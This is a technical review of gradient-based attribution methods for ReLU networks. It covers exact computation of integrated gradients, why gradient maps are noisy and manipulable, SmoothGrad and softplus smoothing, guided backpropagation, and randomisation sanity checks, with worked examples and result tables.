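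However, averages over several routes also satisfy these axioms. Shapley values are one example, averaging over every order in which the features can be switched one at a time. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x1, while Shapley values assign 1/2 to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one method over the other is "somewhat subjective". Their practical argument is stronger, because an image with 10,000 pixels has 10,000! possible orders, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

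Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post about attributing activity between hidden layers, adds an axiom that singles out the straight-line path. It requires that when the coordinates are rotated so that the activation vector lies along a single axis, that axis gets all the attribution. This is reasonable for hidden layers, whose coordinates are partly arbitrary, but less so for pixels or table columns, which have individual meanings. The post offers no principled way to choose the baseline. One commenter rejected completeness as a requirement and saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline.

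Ancona and colleagues found that measuring the effect of removing each feature alone best identified the few most important features, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT better predicted the effect of removing many features together. In one experiment, they removed pixels from a handwritten zero in the order of their attributions. The score changed faster at first when pixels were ranked by the effect of removing each one alone, but after about 20 pixels, the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. That network used sigmoid units, but they found a similar pattern across their other tasks.

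### Finding every region on a line

Programs approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. They advise checking that the attributions add up to roughly the output difference, and using more points if they don't.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested this advice by computing the integral exactly. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds every border that a line crosses by following the line through the network one layer at a time:

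1. A linear layer turns a straight segment into another straight segment, so it adds no borders.
2. At a ReLU layer, suppose a unit's pre-activation is q at the start of the segment and r at the end. It reaches zero at the fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along. If this fraction lies between 0 and 1, the algorithm splits the segment there.
3. At a max-pooling layer, the algorithm splits the segment wherever the winner of a window changes.
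4. The algorithm then follows each piece separately through the next layer.

On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the first layer's pre-activations go from 0 to 3, 1 and −1, so none crosses zero inside the segment. In the second layer, g1 goes from −1 to 1 and crosses zero halfway along, while g2 goes from 0 to 2. The crossing divides the line into two pieces. Weighting one gradient from each piece by the piece's length gives the exact attributions.

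With n units in each of L ReLU layers, the number of pieces could grow as n^L. But most ReLUs keep the same state along a given line, and the algorithm often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. On large ImageNet networks it took over an hour, because of their very large max-pooling layers.

Sotoudeh and Thakur computed exact integrated gradients for three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, with a black image as the baseline. They measured the error of the usual approximation when it used just enough points for the attributions to sum approximately to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline. They also counted how many points each way of averaging the gradients needed to come within 5% of the exact result and remain there when up to five more points were added.

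| Network | Error of the usual approximation | Gradients for the exact result | Points needed, left sum | Points needed, right sum | Points needed, trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24.95% | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 24.05% | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Big | 45.34% | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

The left sum takes the gradient at the start of each step, the right sum at the end, and the trapezoidal rule averages the two. The trapezoidal rule needed 20–40% fewer points per image on average, but in every network it was worse than the other sums for some images. The averages leave out a few images that needed more than 1,000 points.

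These results suggest that the recommended range of 20 to 300 points was reasonable but that the check on the sum was weak, because errors in different features can cancel. For example, the network ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2 − 1) outputs 0 at both (0, 0) and (2, 2). Its gradient is (0, 0) on the first half of the line between them and (1, −1) on the second half, so the exact attributions are (1, −1). Using only the gradient at the end of the line gives attributions of (2, −2), which also sum to 0 and so pass the check exactly.

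Sotoudeh and Thakur used the same algorithm to measure how quickly the gradient changes near an image. They followed the line from each test image to an adversarial example, a slightly altered copy that the network misclassifies. They made the adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Averaged along the line, the gradient differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250%. For normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, the adversarial direction typically crossed 1.78 times as many regions as a random direction of the same length.

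Sotoudeh and Thakur take this as evidence against a popular theory that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear. The step along the original gradient's signs still changed the classification, so the gradient retained some useful information about direction, but it was not an accurate linear model of the network even over this small distance.

### Later work on computing the integral

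*SyReNN* (2021) describes a tool that incorporates Sotoudeh and Thakur's method. The tool found the regions on 100 lines in 20.8 seconds for the small network, 183.3 for the medium one and 615.5 for the big one, or about 0.2 to 6 seconds per line. An exact result is therefore practical for networks of this size if one needs only a few explanations.

To make the approximation converge faster, *Explaining Explanations* (2020) replaces ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it, and proves for a one-layer network that more smoothing reduces the error for a given number of points. The resulting attributions describe the smoothed network, which differs slightly from the original.

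*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) spaces the sample points unevenly to minimise an estimate of the error. The estimate depends on how fast the gradient changes at each point. In an exact ReLU network, the gradient is constant inside each region and changes only in jumps at the borders, so the estimate does not capture the source of the error.

The midpoint rule takes the gradient at the middle of each step. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how language models refuse requests, uses this rule because its error shrinks with the square of the number of steps, whereas the error of the left and right sums shrinks only in proportion to the number. The faster rate requires a smooth gradient. If the gradient jumps inside a step, the midpoint rule can be wrong by up to half the step's length times the jump, so doubling the number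 of steps only halves this maximum error.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) changes the quantity being computed by averaging over many baselines on the line. This is equivalent to weighting some parts of the line more than others, and the attributions generally no longer add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the original baseline. If the baselines in the small network are spread evenly between (0, 0) and (2, 1), the attributions are (2, 0.5). They sum to 2.5, which is the output of 4 at the input minus the average output of 1.5 along the line.

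The check on the sum is still used. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) justifies it by proving that the completeness error equals the numerical error in the integral of the sum of all the features' terms. The theorem is correct, but it concerns only the total. A large completeness error shows that the approximation is poor, but individual attributions can still be wrong when the error is small, as in the example with ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2 − 1).

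## Why are gradient maps noisy and unstable?

The gradient map of a photograph tends to highlight the object, but it also contains scattered bright pixels with no obvious meaning. It can also change a great deal when the image hardly changes. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) tracked the derivative for one pixel while gradually adding a little noise to an image. The image looked the same to a person and the network kept classifying it correctly, but the derivative fluctuated widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

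The path sum suggests two causes. A pixel's derivative may be a small remainder after large positive and negative path weights cancel, and two similar images may have few active paths in common. The network's function may also really be that irregular, in which case the map is correct.

### Cancelling paths

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) proves that each entry of a ReLU network's gradient is the difference between two non-negative totals, one from paths that raise the output and one from paths that lower it. In the small network at (2, 1), the active paths from x2 have weights 2, 2 and −2, so the totals are 4 and 2 and the derivative is 2. When g1 closes at x2 = 0.5, the positive total drops to 0 and the negative total stays at 2, so the derivative becomes −2.

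In a large network, the totals can be far larger than their difference. Suppose 10,000 active paths start at a pixel and each has a weight of +1 or −1 at random. Each total is then about 5,000, but the difference is typically only about 100, the square root of the number of paths. Closing 1% of the paths removes 100 terms, which typically add up to about 10, so the derivative changes by about 10%. Closing a quarter of the paths changes it by about half.

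Training gives path weights more structure than this, and paths through the same unit switch on and off together. The calculation shows that cancellation can make a gradient unstable, but not how much of the noise in a trained network comes from cancellation.

### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, calculated how similar the gradients at two inputs are in an untrained network, whose weights are random and independent with a mean of zero. Two different paths always differ in at least one weight, so their path weights are uncorrelated. When we multiply the gradients at two inputs and average over the random weights, only the paths that are active for both inputs leave anything behind. If each input has the same number of active paths, then

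correlation = (paths active for both inputs) / (paths active for each input).

Balduzzi and colleagues consider two inputs and assume that half the units in each layer are open for each input and a quarter are open for both, as if independent coin flips set the gates. With N units in each of L layers, each input has (N/2)^L active paths and the two inputs share (N/4)^L. The correlation between their gradients is therefore 1/2^L, or about 0.001 after ten layers.

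Skip connections slow this decay because they have no gates, so they pass gradients back in the same way for both inputs. In a simple residual network, each layer doubles the gradient's variance, with equal parts from the skip connection and the ReLU units. The two inputs share all of the skip connection's part but only half of the ReLU units' part, so each layer multiplies the correlation by (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4. Batch normalization slows the decay much further, especially if the network multiplies the output of each layer's ReLU units by a small factor β before adding it to the skip connection.

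| Untrained network | Correlation after L layers | At 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2^L | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| Residual, no batch normalization | (3/4)^L | about 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Residual, batch normalization, β = 1 | roughly 1/√L | 0.1 |
| Residual, batch normalization, β = 0.1 | roughly 1/(0.1·√L) for large L | 0.7 |

Balduzzi and colleagues built networks with a single input and 200 units per layer and plotted the derivative at 256 evenly spaced points. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated. The derivative of a 50-layer residual network fell in between. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images showed the same contrast between plain and residual designs.

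They also initialized deep networks so that pairs of ReLUs combine as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, which makes the whole network linear at first. Networks with about 200 layers and no skip connections then trained about as well as residual networks. This is evidence that shattering harms training, but it doesn't test attribution maps.

The theory has two limits as an explanation of noisy maps. It describes untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The coin-flip assumption also fits two unrelated images better than an image and a slightly altered copy, which share far more gates. But the same path count shows that depth magnifies small differences. If two inputs share 99% of their open units in every layer, the correlation after 50 layers is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, compared with about 0.08 if they share 95%.

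### How close trained networks are to a gate flip

Lee and colleagues measured the distance from each input to the nearest gate flip in a trained four-layer network for handwritten digits. Each of the 10,000 test digits fell in a different linear region, and for half of them the nearest flip was no more than about 0.0006 away. Adding a training penalty that keeps pre-activations away from zero and their gradients small raised this median distance to 0.0092 while accuracy stayed at 98%. A stronger penalty raised it to 0.0297 but lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

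A nearby border doesn't necessarily make the gradient unstable, because flipping one unit among thousands may change it little. Calculating these distances required too much computation for an 18-layer ResNet that classified photographs, so Lee and colleagues measured the change in its gradient directly. Training with the penalty reduced the median change under small random shifts of the image by only 6%, although it reduced the largest change by 28%, and accuracy stayed about the same.

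### Changing the map without changing the prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet images that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly. They randomly shifted every pixel value up or down by 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. For the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT alike, fewer than 300 of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. The maps still kept some of their structure, since two random sets of 1,000 pixels from a 224 by 224 image would share only about 20. Ghorbani and colleagues also observed that the overall shape of the maps stayed much the same.

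Deliberate changes to the image disrupted the maps more. Gradient descent cannot find changes that alter a ReLU network's gradient, because the second derivatives are zero, so Ghorbani and colleagues searched with a smooth version of ReLU and tested the resulting images on the original network. For a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it. Their attacks never changed the predicted class and barely changed the network's confidence. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, which is consistent with its averaging over many regions.

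Gradient maps are unstable partly because images have so many pixels. Suppose a unit has 150,528 weights of equal size whose squares add up to 1. Changing each input value by 0.01, in the direction of its weight's sign, raises the pre-activation by 0.01·√150,528, or about 3.9. Tiny changes to individual pixels can therefore add up to a change large enough to flip the unit's gate. As expected from this argument, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the much smaller CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack.

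Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target of their choice. They used gradient descent to find an image x′ near the original x that minimises

‖h(x′) − target‖² + γ·‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the map, g is the network's output and γ sets how much weight to give to keeping the output fixed. In one example, a photograph of a dog received the map of a cat. They attacked 100 ImageNet images for each of six attribution methods, using VGG16. The maps closely resembled their targets, every image kept its predicted class, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001. They got comparable results with three other architectures.

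The small network's gradient also changes abruptly at x2 = 0.5. The output is 3.02 at both (2, 0.49) and (2, 0.51), but the gradient changes from (2, −2) to (2, 2). Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which the output is constant, and in a ReLU network this surface is flat except for sharp bends where gates flip. Between these two points, the surface turns by 90 degrees.

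These attacks are a practical problem for anyone who relies on a map, such as a doctor checking a diagnosis. *Playing the Network Backward* points out that fragile attributions matter more now that people also use them to correct and steer models.

### Is the noise an error?

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the maps are correct both before and after an attack, because the gradient measures sensitivity at a particular input and the network's sensitivities really do differ between the two inputs. On this view, the fragility lies in the network rather than the method. Smilkov and colleagues also considered this possibility but favoured the hypothesis that the noise comes from "essentially meaningless local variations" in the derivatives. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise reflects features the network has learned or a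 limitation of the method.

The gradient is exact inside each linear region, so the noise is not a measurement error. It is uncertain, though, whether we can infer anything about the effect of larger changes from the network's sensitivity to a tiny one. If the nearest gate flip is 0.0006 away, the gradient may describe a range of inputs too small to matter.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues proposed averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

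SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n)·Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ),

where each εₖ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In a piecewise-linear network, this is an average of the effective weights of nearby regions, and each region counts in proportion to how often the noise lands in it. Equivalently, each path's weight counts in proportion to how often the path is active.

*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* reports that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the clearest maps and that using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. It evaluates the maps by eye on 200 images, since there was no correct map to compare them with. The results show that SmoothGrad makes maps easier to read, but not that it makes them more accurate.

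In the small network near (2, 0.5), the derivative with respect to x2 jumps from −2 below the border to +2 above it. Averaging over noisy copies of the input makes this change gradual. If a share p of the copies lies above the border, the average derivative is 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2. At x2 = 0.51 with σ = 0.1, about 54% of the copies lie above the border, so the average is 0.16. At x2 = 0.49, it is −0.16.

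The same share is also the average state of g1's gate. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, observe that if a pre-activation varies around z with a normal distribution of standard deviation s, its gate is open a fraction Φ(z/s) of the time, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Replacing every gate with its average gives exactly SmoothGrad's result if only one gate on each path can flip. If several can flip, SmoothGrad's result also depends on whether they tend to flip together. Satkiewicz and colleagues use these soft gates only on the backward pass, which leaves the network's output unchanged.

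### Replacing ReLU with softplus

Dombrowski and colleagues instead smooth the function itself, by replacing each ReLU with

softplus(z) = (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz)).

For large β, the softplus function (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)) is almost the same as ReLU. Its derivative is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. The gradient is still a sum over paths, but every path now contributes because each gate is strictly between 0 and 1. With β = 10, a unit with a pre-activation of −0.02 has a gate of 0.45, while one with a pre-activation of −8 has a gate of practically zero. With an ordinary ReLU, both gates would be exactly 0.

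The table gives the derivative with respect to x2 at x1 = 2 for the original network, for SmoothGrad, and for the network with softplus in all five units.

| x2 | Gradient | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | Softplus, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −2 | −1.37 | −1.52 |
| 0.49 | −2 | −0.16 | −0.20 |
| 0.51 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 1.37 | 1.52 |
| 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Replacing ReLU with softplus produces gradient maps that closely match those from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for a single ReLU unit, the softplus gradient equals the average ReLU gradient under noise that closely resembles a normal distribution. The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, but the maps look similar there too. Softplus needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy.

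They also prove that moving along a surface of constant output can change the direction of a softplus network's gradient by at most β·C times the distance moved, where C depends on the weights. A smaller β therefore limits manipulation more tightly. In their experiments, lowering β to about 1 largely restored the original maps of manipulated images. Smoothed maps were also considerably harder to manipulate when the attack targeted them.

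### Does a smoothed map explain the right function?

SmoothGrad approximates the gradient of a different function, the network's output averaged over the noise. At (2, 0.5) that function equals 3.16, while the network outputs 3 and the softplus network outputs 3.14. Raising or lowering x2 by 0.1 from this point raises the network's output by 0.2, but the smoothed derivative with respect to x2 is zero, which suggests that x2 has no effect. The derivative is zero because averaging cancels the positive and negative slopes on either side of the point.

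The difference can be much larger in deep networks. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) points out that softplus turns 0 into a positive number, and that stacking it increases this offset. With β = 1, applying softplus n times to 0 gives log(n + 1), or about 3.9 after 50 applications, where ReLU gives 0. The paper proposes a centred version of softplus to correct this.

A related problem is that SmoothGrad's noise can produce images that the network would never receive. A black pixel with the value 0, for example, has negative brightness in half of the noisy copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range samples and estimates their share at up to 12.6%.

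One defense of the average is that it measures something different from the derivative at a single point. If we know x2 only to within 0.1, the sign of the derivative at exactly 0.49 is of little use, and the average sensitivity over the plausible values may be more informative. But that average depends on σ. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting such assumptions with the map, which seems the minimum here, since a reader cannot tell from a smooth map how much smoothing produced it.

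In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) instead propose training a smooth network from the start, so that its plain gradient is smooth and still describes the network in use. They measured a map's complexity by its average spatial frequency, which is higher for grainy maps. They defined the "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the gradients of the network and its smoothed substitute, summed over the data. Since the substitute is usually unavailable, they estimated the gap from the change in average frequency.

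The table gives their results for convolutional networks trained on ten ImageNet classes, averaged over 1,000 images and multiplied by 10,000.

| Method | ReLU network: frequency | ReLU network: gap | Softplus network (β = 0.9): frequency | Softplus network: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

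The softplus network's plain gradient was smoother than SmoothGrad's map of the ReLU network, and SmoothGrad had little graininess left to remove from it. This supports the view that much of the graininess is a property of the function itself. In a ResNet50 trained normally on ImageNet, SmoothGrad lowered the frequency only from 0.263 to 0.247, so the size of the trade-off depends on the network.

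However, the estimated gap is a weak measure of faithfulness. A large gap shows that smoothing has changed the map, but two maps that highlight opposite halves of an image can have the same average frequency, and their estimated gap would be zero. Training with softplus also produces a different network, so its smooth gradient cannot explain an existing ReLU network. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a set validation accuracy to keep the comparison fair, and the ReLU networks typically reached it faster.

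Other researchers measure faithfulness by changing the input and comparing the effect on the output with the map. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, cites a 2020 result that smoothing gradient attributions made them less faithful.

### Training for stable maps

Other training methods also make gradients more stable. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) combines softplus with weight decay and a penalty on second derivatives. Stronger weight decay made the maps more stable. A weight decay of 0.0005 also improved accuracy, but accuracy dropped at 0.01 and above.

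*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) finds that adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, makes gradient maps sparser and more stable relative to changes in the input, but less stable relative to changes in the output. The maps also sometimes omit relevant parts of the object. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training restored much of the lost stability and kept the maps sparse. People also rated the resulting maps as more sufficient and trustworthy, although such ratings don't measure whether a map describes the network correctly.

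## What happens when a method changes the gates on the backward pass?

Softplus and SmoothGrad make gradient maps less noisy by blending nearby gate patterns. Other methods leave the network's function unchanged and change only how signals pass backward through each ReLU. Their maps are often far clearer than gradient maps, but the values are no longer derivatives, and it is not obvious what they measure.

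### Three backward rules

On the backward pass, a ReLU unit receives a signal r from the layer above and either passes it down unchanged or replaces it with zero. In ordinary backpropagation, r is the derivative of the output with respect to the unit's value. With z for the unit's pre-activation, the rules are:

| Method | The unit passes r on if |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | z > 0 |
| DeconvNet | r > 0 |
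| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and r > 0 |

Zeiler and Fergus designed DeconvNet to show which part of an image activates a given unit. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) applied it to a classifier they built without pooling, and it produced no recognisable image structure for the higher layers. They proposed guided backpropagation, which restores the forward gate and, like DeconvNet, removes negative signals. These signals come from units that lower the output under study.

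To compare the methods, they replaced the trained network's strides with max pooling so that DeconvNet would have a record of pooling winners. Judging the images by eye, they found that guided backpropagation gave equally clear images with and without that record, whereas DeconvNet failed completely without it.

The next table shows the signals in the small network at (2, 1), where h3 is the only closed unit. It covers the usual output, y = 2·g1 + g2, and a second output, g2 − g1.

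| Output and method | Passed on by g1, g2 | Passed on by h1, h2, h3 | Result for (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| y, plain gradient | 2, 1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 2) |
| y, DeconvNet | 2, 1 | 2, 0, 1 | (1, 3) |
| y, guided backpropagation | 2, 1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 2) |
| g2 − g1, plain gradient | −1, 1 | −1, 3, 0 | (2, −4) |
| g2 − g1, DeconvNet | 0, 1 | 0, 2, 1 | (1, −1) |
| g2 − g1, guided backpropagation | 0, 1 | 0, 2, 0 | (2, −2) |

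For y, DeconvNet wrongly opens two paths through the closed unit h3: x1–h3–g2, with weight −1, and x2–h3–g2, with weight 1. The result, (1, 3), is the correct gradient at (1, 2) but not at (2, 1). DeconvNet gives (1, 3) at every input because, without pooling, its rule doesn't depend on the input. Guided backpropagation gives the correct gradient for y, but only because no unit here receives a negative backward signal.

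For g2 − g1, the unit g1 receives the signal −1, so DeconvNet and guided backpropagation both drop all four input paths through it. The two paths from x1 have weights −1 and 1, which cancel, so guided backpropagation still gives the right derivative for x1. The two from x2 both have weight −1, and dropping them halves the derivative that guided backpropagation gives for x2. Guided backpropagation drops x1–h2–g1 even though this path raises the output, because the filter acts at g1, before the signal reaches the negative weight between h2 and g1.

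Only the gradient of g2 remains. Guided backpropagation would give the same (2, −2) for g2 − 100·g1, whose gradient is (2, −202). The map can therefore omit evidence against a class, however strong that evidence is.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Guided maps of a photograph look much the same whichever class they are meant to explain. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, traced this to the backward filter. They analysed a network with an input layer, one convolutional ReLU layer and a linear output layer, with all weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c.

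Let u be the pixel values in a small image patch, w the weights of one filter, and v the output weight connecting the filter's response at that patch to the class score. When w·u is positive, the filter adds v·w to the gradient at the patch, while guided backpropagation adds ReLU(v)·w. Otherwise, the filter adds nothing in either case.

The forward gate lets through only filters whose weights point to the same side as the patch. In the small network, h2 and h3 have opposite weights, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the one that is open always has a positive product with the input. Over many random filters, the components in all other directions cancel, which leaves

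average of w, counting closed filters as zero = (c/√(2π)) · u/‖u‖.

Under guided backpropagation, the average of ReLU(v) is also c/√(2π), so the map at the patch is close to a positive multiple of the patch itself. Adding up the overlapping patches reproduces the image. The class affects the map only through v, and ReLU(v) has the same average for every class, so every class gets the same map.

In the plain gradient, v keeps its sign and averages to zero, so about half the open filters add something like the patch and the other half subtract it, which leaves noise. DeconvNet without pooling also gives noise because, without a forward gate, w averages to zero.

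The formula divides by the length of u, so a faint patch appears in the map as strongly as a vivid one. Nie and colleagues get "map ≈ image" by assuming that all patches have the same length. Without that assumption, the map is the image with its local contrast evened out.

Small filters also help reproduce the input image. For a patch of 3 by 3 colour pixels, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of 1,000 filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected layer would need far more units, because each unit takes all 150,528 input values. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters reproduced a photograph of a tabby cat, while a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise. Even with the photograph reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than 64 filters did.

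Making a random network deeper changes little, because the signal that reaches the first layer is still roughly independent noise with mean zero. This signal takes the place of v.

Max pooling makes DeconvNet behave like guided backpropagation. On the backward pass, pooling sends the signal only to the unit that had the largest output in each window, and after a ReLU that unit is open unless all the outputs are zero. Pooling therefore supplies most of the forward gating that DeconvNet lacks. If the four pre-activations in a window had independent random signs, all would be negative in only one window out of 16. Adding a pooling layer to the random network changed DeconvNet's output from noise to a recognisable cat. The match is imperfect because pooling can select a closed unit or leave out an open one, and Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the odd textures in DeconvNet's images.

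### Does this hold for trained networks?

The theory is less rigorous for trained networks, whose weights are far from random. Nie and colleagues argue that trained first-layer filters respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges disappear from the map, and that later convolutional layers remove more of the background. They argue that the fully connected layers then combine what is left in nearly the same way for every class. To support this last claim, they compared the histograms of the weights into two units of VGG16 and found them similar. This is weak evidence, because two quite different lists of weights can have the same histogram.

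Their experiments on the trained VGG16 are more convincing. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they picked two classes at random and measured the distance between the maps for those classes. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. They also kept the trained weights up to the last block of convolutional layers and randomised everything above. The guided map stayed almost the same, even though the network could no longer classify anything.

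In another test, Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network labelled it "busby". The gradient map changed greatly, but the guided map barely changed. They take the change in the gradient map as confirmation that the gradient is sensitive to the class. But Ghorbani and colleagues found that gradient maps also change under random noise that doesn't change the predicted class, so only the stability of the guided map is informative here.

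### Randomisation tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned the idea into a general test. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps from the output to the input, and compared each new map with the original. They did the same with smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

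The gradient changed substantially, but the guided backpropagation attributions did not change at any stage on any of the networks. Randomising one layer at a time also made almost no difference to them.

With gradient × input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomization, but the ranking of the signed values lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. Multiplying by the input preserves the outline even if the gradient is noise, so someone who looked only at absolute values could easily miss that the explanation had become meaningless.

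Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training images. Guided maps of these networks differed from those of normally trained networks, but they still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit, so they would look like sensible explanations.

An edge detector, which uses no network, produces very similar pictures. Adebayo and colleagues show how gates can produce this result in a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The derivative at a pixel is the sum of the nine filter weights, each multiplied by the gate at one of the nine positions where the filter covers that pixel. The derivative is constant in a uniform area, where all nine gates have the same state, and changes near an edge, where the gates differ. So even the plain gradient outlines edges in this network, whether or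 not the network is trained.

Randomising a network's weights can change its guided backpropagation map. Nie and colleagues found that the map reproduces every detail of the image when VGG16 has random weights, but leaves out much of the background when the network is trained. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain why randomisation in particular still changes the map so little. They prove a version of the image-recovery theorem that requires only that the weights point evenly in all directions, as randomised weights usually do.

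They then damaged the top layers differently, by setting most of the weights to zero. In a fully connected layer, for example, they kept only 0.25% of the inputs. The guided maps lost much of their content. A method can therefore be insensitive to random weights and still depend on them in other ways.

Some LRP rules also fail the test, but for a different reason. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) proves that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. LRP rules that use only positive contributions multiply such matrices on the backward pass, so almost any starting signal ends up in the same direction. Zheng and colleagues note that this proof does not cover guided backpropagation, which keeps negative weights.

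Networks that compute differently can also produce similar attribution maps. *Playing the Network Backward* treats the backward pass as a probability distribution over paths and measures the distance between two of these distributions. This distance distinguishes trained networks from randomised ones even when their maps look alike. It is a better diagnostic for researchers, but it doesn't help someone who has only the map.

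### How a map can find the object and still ignore the class

Guided backpropagation is still used, often as part of Guided Grad-CAM. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided map by Grad-CAM, a coarse map that weights the features of the last convolutional layer by the gradient of the class score. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict named concepts before they predict a class, uses Guided Grad-CAM to check whether a concept's map falls on the right part of the object.

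A map that hardly depends on the class can do well on localisation checks. Most labelled photographs have one main object, which contains many of the strong edges, and trained convolutional layers filter out plain background. The guided backpropagation map therefore highlights the object whichever class it is meant to explain. A localisation score only compares the map with the object's position, so it doesn't test whether the map describes the network's computation.

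Recent benchmarks show that a high score can mean little. *READ* (2026) tested a fixed map of the centre of the frame on video clips with marked hands and objects. The map scored well even though it doesn't depend on the clip, the network or the class. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, but did not include guided backpropagation. On convolutional networks, Grad-CAM and a variant scored best at hitting the object's bounding box, but tests with exact object outlines showed that this was largely because the box test is too easy.

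The choice of method also affects which network appears to rely on the right part of the input. *CBM-Bench* ranked six networks by localisation, once with Guided Grad-CAM and once with gradient × input. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.03, 0.54 and −0.26 on its three datasets. Six networks are too few for precise correlations, but the rankings clearly do not agree.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used a harder test, with a shape and a digit in each image. It trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network than for a trained one. The paper concludes that the original randomisation test depends on the data and gives no reason to prefer the gradient over guided backpropagation.

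This is compatible with the findings of Nie and colleagues. A network trained only to name shapes can learn convolutional filters that don't respond to digits, and guided maps do depend on those filters. Guided backpropagation can therefore show which objects a network has learned to use, but it is a poor way to find out why the network scores one class higher than another.

### Soft gates on the backward pass

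Satkiewicz and colleagues keep negative signals and soften the forward gates instead. Their argument is that a hard gate can remove part of a coherent feature because one unit happens to be slightly below zero. They therefore use the average gate over nearby inputs. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and τ for the assumed spread of the pre-activation, they multiply the backward signal at each ReLU by

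Φ(z/τ), with τ = 0.6,

and divide the signal at a max-pooling window among the units in proportion to

exp(zᵢ/τ), with τ = 0.3,

where zᵢ is the value of unit i. In a window with the values 3, 1, 0 and 2, the winner receives about 96% of the signal and the runner-up 3%. If the runner-up's value were 2.999, the two would receive nearly equal shares.

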